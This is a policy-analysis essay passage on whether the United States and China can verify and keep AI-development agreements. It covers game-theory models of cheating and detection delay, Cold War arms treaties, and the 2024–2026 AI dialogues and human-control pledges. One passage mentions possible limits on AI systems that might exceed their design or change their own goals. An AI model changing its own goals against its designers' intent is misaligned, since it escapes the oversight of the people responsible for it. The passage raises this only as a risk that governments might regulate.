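The satellites that disproved the missile gap also showed American analysts where the Soviet missiles were. There were only a few, at fixed sites that could not withstand a nuclear attack. During the Berlin crisis that autumn, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, proposed planning for a limited nuclear first strike on "the handful of Soviet ICBMs", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Kennedy did not order a strike, but the satellite findings had made it possible to consider one.

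Washington then told Moscow what it knew. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, recalled in a WGBH interview that by early 1961 he and McNamara had concluded that the missile gap was in America's favour. He made this public in a speech on 21 October. The news should have calmed the American side of the arms race, but it also showed Khrushchev that his rival knew how weak he was. He sent missiles to Cuba the next year, in Acton's view partly because he feared an American first strike.

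So the same information can improve arms-race stability and damage crisis stability. In the earlier example, the losses and risks of a strike came to 12, so a strike was worthwhile only if its expected gain was higher. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 28 percent chance that Beijing will win a decisive advantage, and that a strike on China's data centres would have a 40 percent chance of working. The expected gain is 0.4 × 0.28 × 100 = 11.2, so Washington does not strike. Beijing then opens its sites. Washington's estimate of the danger falls to 20 percent, but it now knows which buildings matter, and a strike's chance of success rises to 70 percent. The expected gain is now 14, so a strike is worthwhile. Openness would have had to lower Washington's estimate below about 17 percent to prevent this.

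Listing the biggest data centres in a register is less dangerous, because satellites have already found many of them and an attacker would learn little new. An agreement could leave out more sensitive details, such as which buildings are used for military work or where a government keeps spare copies of its models. For example, inspectors might count chips as they leave the factory and publish national totals without addresses, though the totals would not show how the chips were used.

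It also matters whether rivals protect their weapons before opening them to inspection. By 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits that satellites could check, both had missiles on submarines, so neither could disarm the other by learning where its silos were. If the United States and China followed the same order, they would protect their AI systems first and open them to inspection later. But each country would then have to tolerate the other's precautions for years, and those precautions, like sabotage threats, can look like a bid for dominance.

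### What one rival saves

Having one rival makes several of these problems easier. An inspected country reveals its secrets to one potential enemy, rather than the four it would face if five powers inspected one another. Aarne and Petrie's scheme of duplicate processors also works best with a few distrustful blocs, "ideally two", because each extra bloc would want its own processor. Analysts can also spend their careers learning how a single government builds things.

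However, concentrating on one rival did not stop the Americans from overestimating the Soviet missile force in the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s. The CIA consulted about 40 outside missile experts in 1958 and 1959, and agencies could record their dissents, but all of them lacked the same evidence. British analysts, who did not share American assumptions, made a closer estimate. Two powers that watch only each other may have fewer second opinions from third countries.

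The two governments would also have to watch other countries. The companies that make AI chips and their components are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and Chinese firms have rented computing power in Southeast Asia. Epoch could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, and it attributes about three times as many of them to other owners as to China. An American inspector with free access to every data centre in China would still have to find out who was using the chips attributed to other owners.

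## Judging whether two parties can agree and keep an agreement

Even if the United States and China could each see what the other was building, they would still have to agree on limits and respect them when breaking them would be advantageous. Many political scientists expect two countries to manage this better than a larger group would. Two countries have only one relationship to negotiate and monitor, while five have ten.

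The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that large groups struggle to provide things that benefit everyone, because each member hopes the others will contribute. Waltz described the same behavior among states as buck-passing. In an AI agreement, each state would hope that others would take on the burden of inspecting and punishing. The political scientist Kenneth Oye thought that large groups also have trouble punishing only the cheat. If one of five states cheats and the rest respond by speeding up their own AI development, they also harm the states that kept their word.

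### A rule for when a promise keeps itself

No court can enforce an agreement between great powers, so it lasts only if each side would lose more by cheating than it would gain. In the four-box race, a country that raced while its rival paced got 80, two that both paced got 50 each, and two that both raced got 5 each. Suppose the two countries play that game every year. Each paces unless it catches the other racing, in which case it races forever. If cheating goes unnoticed for k years, the cheat gets 80 instead of 50 in each of those years, and 5 instead of 50 in every year after that. Restraint lasts if

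dᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

The weight that a government puts on next year relative to this year is d, so a d of 0.9 means that 100 next year is worth 90 now. T, R and P are the yearly gains from cheating (80), mutual restraint (50) and mutual racing (5). The right-hand side is therefore 30 ÷ 75, or 0.4. If five states shared the same prize, each would get 20 under mutual restraint and −16 under mutual racing, and the right-hand side would be about 0.63. The table gives the lowest d at which restraint lasts.

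| Years before cheating comes to light | Two states | Five states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Having only two parties makes an agreement easier to keep, but slow detection can cancel that advantage. Two states that need four years to discover cheating have to be about as patient as five states that need two years.

A government's d reflects both its patience and the chance that the arrangement will still exist next year. If a government discounts the future by 5 percent a year and sees a 30 percent chance each year that a new president or a war will end the deal even if neither side cheats, its d is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. That is high enough to sustain the agreement if the other side discovers cheating within two years, but not if discovery takes four.

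The rule also assumes that one breach ends cooperation for good. That threat is hard to believe, because both sides would prefer to forgive each other and go back to 50 a year. A shorter punishment can work if detection is quick. With d at 0.9 and cheating exposed after one year, the threat of a single year of racing is enough to deter cheating. If exposure takes four years, the punishment has to last five. Each year of mutual racing carries a 30 percent risk of disaster in this example, so slow detection makes the punishment much more dangerous.

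### If the cheat might win outright

The threat of retaliation works only if the victim can still retaliate. Suppose that in each year of undetected racing the cheat has a chance w of gaining a decisive advantage, after which it collects 80 a year forever. The rule then becomes

(d × (1 − w))ᵏ ≥ 0.4

so a chance of winning outright has the same effect as impatience. If cheating takes four years to discover and w is 10 percent, d has to be at least 0.88 instead of 0.80. At 20 percent it has to be above 0.99, and at 21 percent no amount of patience is enough. If cheating comes to light after one year, by contrast, restraint can survive a w of more than 50 percent.

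A known end date would make an agreement even harder to keep. If both governments knew the year in which AI would settle the contest, neither would have anything to lose by cheating in the year before. Each would expect the other to cheat then, so neither would have a reason for restraint in the year before that, and so on back to the present. An uncertain date avoids this problem, so disagreement among forecasters about when AGI will arrive may help the two sides cooperate. A government that was sure of Brundage's date, the end of 2027, would have little reason to honour an agreement in 2026.

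### Agreeing on terms comes first

In the repeated game, the two sides have already settled the terms of their agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states almost always have to choose among many possible deals before they can enforce one, and that they disagree about which is best. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, a deal is easier to enforce, but each side also holds out for better terms because it will live with them for longer.

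In his model, two states must choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, and they go without any deal until one of them gives in. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year in total, that one deal gives Washington 0.6 and Beijing 0.4, and that the other reverses the shares. Each year without a deal costs each side 0.1. If the two sides do not settle at once, the average delay is

0.2 ÷ discount rate

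which is two years if they discount the future at 10 percent a year, four years at 5 percent, and ten years at 2 percent. Governments with any of these discount rates are patient enough to enforce an equal deal in the earlier game, even if cheating takes four years to detect. The extra patience therefore adds up to eight years of delay and gains nothing in return. Real negotiators can usually split the difference, and the model leaves this out. Fearon thought it still described the American–Soviet arms talks fairly well, because each side often waited for the other to concede.

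Fear of the race shortens the delay before a deal. If each side lost 0.5 a year without a deal instead of 0.1, the average delay at a 10 percent discount rate would fall from two years to just over one. But having only two parties may lengthen the delay. Fearon notes that trade negotiators hurry partly because the other side may find another partner, and if the United States and China are the only two AI powers, neither can turn to anyone else.

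For AI, the hardest term to settle would probably be where to set the limits. A cap that took effect today would preserve an American lead of several months, while one that let China catch up first would erase it. The choice also affects how long the deal would last, because the side with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. If mutual pacing gave Washington 60 and Beijing 40, and cheating took four years to discover, Beijing would need a d of 0.85 to keep its word, compared with 0.80 under an equal deal. At 70 and 30, it would need 0.90.

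Fearon warns that if two governments expect cheating to go undetected, they have no reason to bargain hard, and either may sign whatever the other wants without meaning to comply. Hard bargaining over details can therefore be a sign that they expect cheating to be detected. A quick agreement with no means of checking gives no reason to expect compliance.

### When progress stays hidden

The simple rule ignores the possibility that a cheat may keep its head start after the other party finds out. The economists Fudenberg and Koh built a model around this problem in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from not at all to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace slower than full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would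 end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing in step with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh modeled firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

A firm that is supposed to develop AI no faster than safety research advances can race in secret, because its rival and customers see a new model only some time after the firm has built it. If keeping to that pace means moving at half of full speed, a year of secret racing produces a lead worth six months of full-speed work. The rival can start racing as soon as it finds out, but it can't close the gap while the first firm is still racing.

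The longest delay at which pacing survives depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose that a year of full-speed work makes a firm's own profits grow at a rate of 40 percent and its rival's shrink at a rate of 20 percent. Safety research moves at half speed, both firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, and the risk of disaster is constant while AI is ahead of safety. The formulas in the paper then give these limits:

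| Yearly rate of disaster while racing | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing never holds |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

The limits are very sensitive to the yearly risk. Two governments that put that risk at 11 percent and 15 percent would disagree by a factor of six about how quickly they needed to learn of each other's progress. If both thought it was below 10 percent, even perfect inspection would not keep them to an agreement. Prompt disclosure makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium in every row. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

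*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models stopping instead of pacing. Each of two firms can stop for good, and its rival finds out after a delay. If the delay is too great, a firm that stops alone gives up its position and remains exposed to the danger for too long, so both may race until disaster strikes. If the delay is short enough, both eventually stop. They still go somewhat too far, because each would like the other to stop first, but the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

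The paper then adds distrust by supposing that some firms will never stop. Two firms can end the race by both stopping on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Learning sooner whether the other has stopped makes it safer to go first, but it also tempts each firm to ignore the agreed date and stop only after seeing proof that the other has. With a moderate level of trust, better monitoring can therefore do harm at first.

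The danger in the paper's example is so high that even a small chance that the rival is reasonable matters a great deal. Suppose its unit of time is a year and each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other would ever stop. Agreeing on a date to stop can then work if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, and stopping first works if news takes less than about seven months. Between those limits neither works, and the firms race until disaster. The exact figures mean little outside the example. But if Washington and Beijing hope to stop on an agreed date, modest improvements in monitoring might weaken the agreement, so they should aim for large ones.

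Fudenberg and Koh's paper gives only limited support to the idea that having exactly two parties matters. When firms see each other's actions instantly, they never go beyond a certain level of technology. Fudenberg and Koh note that the same argument works for any number of firms, because each one that stops knows that all the others will see it. The number of parties probably matters more when monitoring is poor, but the paper doesn't include this calculation.

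### What Washington and Moscow managed

The best historical evidence for two-party restraint dates from May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow after two and a half years of talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for missile interceptors. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles and left the Soviet Union with more missiles. The United States accepted this partly because it had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile.

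The conditions were close to ideal by the rule's standards because satellites kept k small, missiles on submarines kept w close to zero, and both governments expected to face each other for decades.

The ABM Treaty even survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Washington protested for years but did not leave the treaty, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could be patient because one radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate. The United States or China might feel less safe if it found that the other had a secret AI project that could be months from a breakthrough.

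The Interim Agreement was less successful because it limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries went on fitting more warheads to each missile, and the American warhead total roughly doubled during the 1970s. A limit on AI training could similarly push companies towards methods it did not cover.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, also had only two parties, but it ended in February 2026. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) gives its terms as 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed launchers for each side, with up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Washington broke off its talks with Moscow on strategic stability, and the next year Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The dispute over Ukraine damaged the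 treaty more than any dispute over missiles did. Two rivals can lose a sound arms agreement because something else has made both expect less from the future.

New START could also be extended only once, and the United States and Russia did so in 2021, so they would have had to bargain again by 2026. By then China's buildup of its own arsenal had changed the balance of power, and Washington wanted China in any new agreement. Days before the treaty expired, Trump said, "We'll just do a better agreement."

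### Why a third party is so hard to add

Averre (2026), in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, interviewed Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who used to run the Russian defence ministry's treaty department. Buzhinsky's main objection to including China in a nuclear deal with the United States and Russia was that "each country has its own subject or object of deterrence". Russia aims its weapons at the United States, Britain and France, and has no quarrel with China. The United States worries about Russia and China, and China about the United States and India. If China joined, he said, Britain, France, India and Pakistan should too. China calls a three-way deal unfair as long as the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger than its own.

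Suppose Washington wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, because they might act together, and Moscow wants as many as Washington. Both can get their wish only if China has none. With only two parties, each can have what it wants if both accept equality.

According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026), the White House announced on 25 September that Trump wanted three-way talks. On 19 November he met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen, and the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, but Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. The United States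 and China had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

Earlier agreements can leave useful habits behind. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Washington and Moscow still follow many of the risk-reduction measures they negotiated during the Cold War, even without New START. Washington has barely any such measures with Beijing. The United States and China would therefore start an AI agreement with less shared experience than the United States and Russia had when New START expired.

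Concerns about third countries have helped end two-party arms treaties before. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, which were not parties to it. When it left the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, it blamed Russian cheating but also complained that the treaty did not limit China.

### Parties outside the deal

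Third states could weaken an AI agreement more quickly than a nuclear one. If the United States and China slowed AI development to half speed, a country one year behind that continued at full speed would catch up in two years. But it would need enough chips, and the two powers could make those hard to get by working together. Both have strong influence over smaller countries, as the United States showed at Suez, and together they could put far more pressure on chip makers than either could alone.

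The companies are a more immediate problem, because they do the work that an agreement would limit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He argues that the American government deliberately chose not to regulate AI. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit powerful models for government review before release, but compliance was voluntary. Washington could hardly promise Beijing that American companies would pace their development while it had no power to make them do so.

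Some company heads say they would like to slow down. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei agreed. But Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Ferguson thinks a deal between the governments would help, because companies would have less reason to compete so ruthlessly if the superpowers competed less.

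Even sincere governments would have to plan for companies that break the rules. Suppose an agreement covers 15 companies, and each has a 3 percent chance per year of committing a breach without its government's knowledge. At least one would do so in about 37 percent of years. If each government responded to any breach by permanently resuming the race, the agreement would last less than three years on average. The two sides would need to be able to distinguish a company's breach from a state's, and to let a government make up for a company's breach by punishing the company.

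Published models change the rule in two opposite ways. They reduce the gain from cheating, because the cheat's rivals can start from a published model that is not far behind. If this cut the cheat's yearly gain from 80 to 65, two states that took four years to discover cheating would need a d of 0.71 instead of 0.80. But published models also help everyone outside the agreement catch up, which makes restraint less valuable. If the yearly gain from mutual pacing fell from 50 to 35 while the gain from cheating stayed at 80, the two states would need a d of 0.88.

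Washington and Beijing might therefore want to restrict the publication of powerful models. China would give up more, because its companies publish most of the strongest ones. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to better chips, and the two sides could then hold out for better terms on that exchange too.

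## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The American and Chinese governments have reached several understandings about AI since 2024, but none limits how fast either country may develop it, so the problem of detecting cheating has hardly come up. The record mainly shows how well the two governments keep talking and whether they interpret their agreements the same way.

### Geneva and the long gap

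On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, published in Pakistan Today as *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), each side described how it saw AI's risks and what it was doing about them at home. China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The ministry listed officials from foreign-policy, trade and technology bodies, but none from either country's defence ministry.

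Neither government made any commitments at the meeting, so there was nothing to verify. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, compares the meeting to "setting up the table". That August, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. According to the Chinese account of their talks, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, the two countries agreed to hold another round of talks on AI.

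The next official round came in September 2026. Shortly before it, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. What the officials learned in Geneva was long out of date by the September meeting, since the length of task that AI can handle grows 128-fold in the 28 months between the two meetings if it doubles every four months.

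### A promise about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they signed no treaty. The agreement covers only the decision to fire, so either government could comply and still use AI to search for submarines, warn of incoming missiles or advise its president on how to respond. Checking compliance would require inspecting nuclear command systems, which neither government would allow.

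A promise that nobody can check may still last if neither side would gain more by secretly breaking it than from mutual restraint. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches probably meets that condition, because a government that let a machine decide would risk a war it did not want. The promise is weakest when a state fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, which is also when it would matter most, because an automatic reply might then look like the state's only means of retaliation.

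Hardly any other cooperation on AI followed until Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, a report by the news agency AFP.

### Beijing, May 2026

After that visit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) used Xi's phrase, describing the two countries as building "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". On AI, the visit led to an agreement between the two presidents to hold a dialogue between their governments, which a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

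Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had already told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Guo spoke only of developing and governing AI for the benefit of humanity.

Both governments would be harmed if terrorists got a model that could break into power grids, so preventing this looks like a good subject for cooperation. But a serious promise to keep strong models out of private hands would restrict their publication, which would hurt China more than the United States.

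### Two versions of the September agreement

Contacts picked up in September. At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, both countries signed a set of principles on emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade talks, in New York. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held the first session of the new AI dialogue during that round of talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

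Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
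| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts are similar enough to suggest that officials drafted them together. Both require only that the two sides meet again and set up a channel.

The difference in names is mostly cosmetic, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The word could still cause trouble later, because if the two governments ever wanted to ban superintelligence in its usual sense, they would first have to distinguish it from the chatbots that Washington now calls by the same name.

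The channel was the more practical result, but the governments left its details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Either government could therefore withhold an incident without breaking a published rule.

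The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Military communications may matter as much as the AI channel, because a commander who sees the other side's forces go on alert needs to reach an officer on that side.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

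The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered a battle but let software choose each target, that would satisfy the second version and violate the first.

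The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more general. It mentioned preventing security risks from AI and keeping the technology under human control, but not limits on military systems, according to the Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (roughly, "An algorithm must not decide over life and death") on volny.centrum.cz. A Chinese officer could truthfully say that Beijing never published the promise Washington described.

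Another question in the article is whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Even the stricter rule might achieve little. If software proposed 300 targets an hour, one officer approving each of them would have 12 seconds per target, which would leave little time for human judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make.

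The Shenzhen understanding is wider than the nuclear one of 2024, so it is harder to keep. Letting machines speed up a conventional battle is much more appealing than letting them launch nuclear weapons. Liao said China's armed forces want AI so they can decide and act faster than an opponent. Each side would gain by cheating and could expect to get away with it because, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Fearon's warning about quick agreements with no means of checking applies here.

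Bessent's account is still evidence of a shared attitude, though not of a rule. Beijing could easily have denied the agreement if he had invented it, and by publicly claiming a promise from Xi, the American administration has also made one itself.

### The November round and the Miami summit

Both governments had promised another AI dialogue in November. A report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly, "The China–US AI dialogue takes the stage"), gave the date as 27 November. No account of the meeting seems to have been published by early December, so it may have taken place quietly, been postponed or never happened.

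In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

The two presidents' next chance to reach an agreement is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), published on the German investment site aktiencheck.de, lists trade, AI regulation and Taiwan among the expected subjects. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the summit, unless it is extended.

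The truce matters to the AI talks because Bessent and He run both, and the AI dialogue is formally part of the trade consultations. The dialogue therefore has senior backing and regular meetings, which the Geneva talks lacked, but a dispute over tariffs or minerals could end the discussion of AI accidents.

### Neither government wants to slow down

In September, Dario Amodei called for pacing the development of frontier AI, which he said would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed fears of AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while Chinese leaders and state media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to preserve the American lead.

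Trump has since said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also told the Shenzhen summit that "we have to watch it". Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first. The Russian site Sia.ru reported his remarks in *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* (roughly, "Chinese experts see no need to slow AI development").

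Gao did accept limits on systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals, while leaving AI progress in general alone. Bessent's talk of keeping human judgment "firmly in command" suggests he might accept similar limits. So the two governments may be able to agree to forbid a particular kind of AI even though both reject a general slowdown. They would then face a shared danger whose threshold is unknown, because nobody can say in advance which model will start changing its goals.

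Washington has meanwhile been acting on its own to slow China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced curbs on renting computing power to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the curbs violated what the two presidents had agreed, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

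Export controls have stayed outside the AI talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said after the New York meeting in September that the discussion of AI had not touched on them, as UDN's *川習會倒數4天！美中同意建立AI對話機制* (roughly, "Four days to the Trump–Xi meeting: US and China agree on AI dialogue") reports. China had raised them in Geneva in 2024. So Washington will not discuss the concession Beijing wants most in that forum, which leaves it little to offer in return for any Chinese restraint.

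In the interview in which he announced the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent also defended the race itself, arguing that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could make the same argument for a Chinese lead.

But Beijing's response to the chip curbs was milder than its words. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted to do. Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a quarrel before a party congress in 2027. Still, this restraint is consistent with Beijing expecting to deal with Washington for a long time, and it is some evidence that the two can absorb a serious grievance. Beijing's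 patience has limits, though, as it announced controls on exports of walking robots soon afterwards.

### A start or a ceiling

Optimists point out that the two governments are now talking. After the May summit, scholars in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising in an assessment published by Fudan University (2026). Xiao argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. Analysts quoted by CBS News valued the September summit for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites speeches by Xi and other Chinese leaders.

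Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he explains that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government in China's position has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. McGuire still thinks the talks are worthwhile because they could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

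The Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, makes a different objection. Its paper *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' approval creates only "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can test models, set thresholds and act on the results. This criticism seems more useful than a general judgment about trust, because the two governments could act on it even if their relations don't improve.

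The history of talks between Washington and Beijing also offers some support for optimism. Godek and Elmgren find that the two governments can sustain talks on shared risks if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. The AI dialogue covers a broad subject, "risks and benefits", and it is not yet clear that it will meet on schedule. The incident channel has a better chance of lasting because its subject is narrower.

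Personal warmth is a weak substitute for regular meetings. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and that known end date makes an arrangement that depends on him harder to sustain.

### Which kind of stability each step serves

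The two governments' specific agreements all concern crisis stability. Keeping nuclear weapons under human control lowers the chance that a machine starts a war, and the incident channel, once it works, should lower the chance that an accident is mistaken for an attack. The Shenzhen understanding would do something similar for conventional forces if both armies followed it. But these steps don't make a deliberate first strike less attractive, because they don't protect either side's missiles or data centres.

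The Geneva talks and the Beijing agreement to hold a dialogue did not directly contribute to either kind of stability. They were useful only as far as they led to something else, and the Geneva talks led to little.

Nothing the two governments have agreed so far promotes arms-race stability. The chip curbs undermine it, because they show Beijing that its access to foreign computing power depends on American goodwill, which gives it a reason to build its own chips faster.

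The comparison of testing methods that Bessent mentioned is the most likely route to arms-race stability. Gilad Abiri suggests in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the two governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, roughly "What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next").

If American models led by eight months, requiring only American companies to test each model for three extra months would shrink the lead between released models to five months. If Chinese companies had to do the same, the lead would stay at eight, and both countries would be more careful without either losing ground. The rule would also be fairly easy to check for released models, because releases are public and each side could examine the other's test results. But it would slow only releases. A company could still use an untested model to build the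 next one, which is where a runaway lead would begin.
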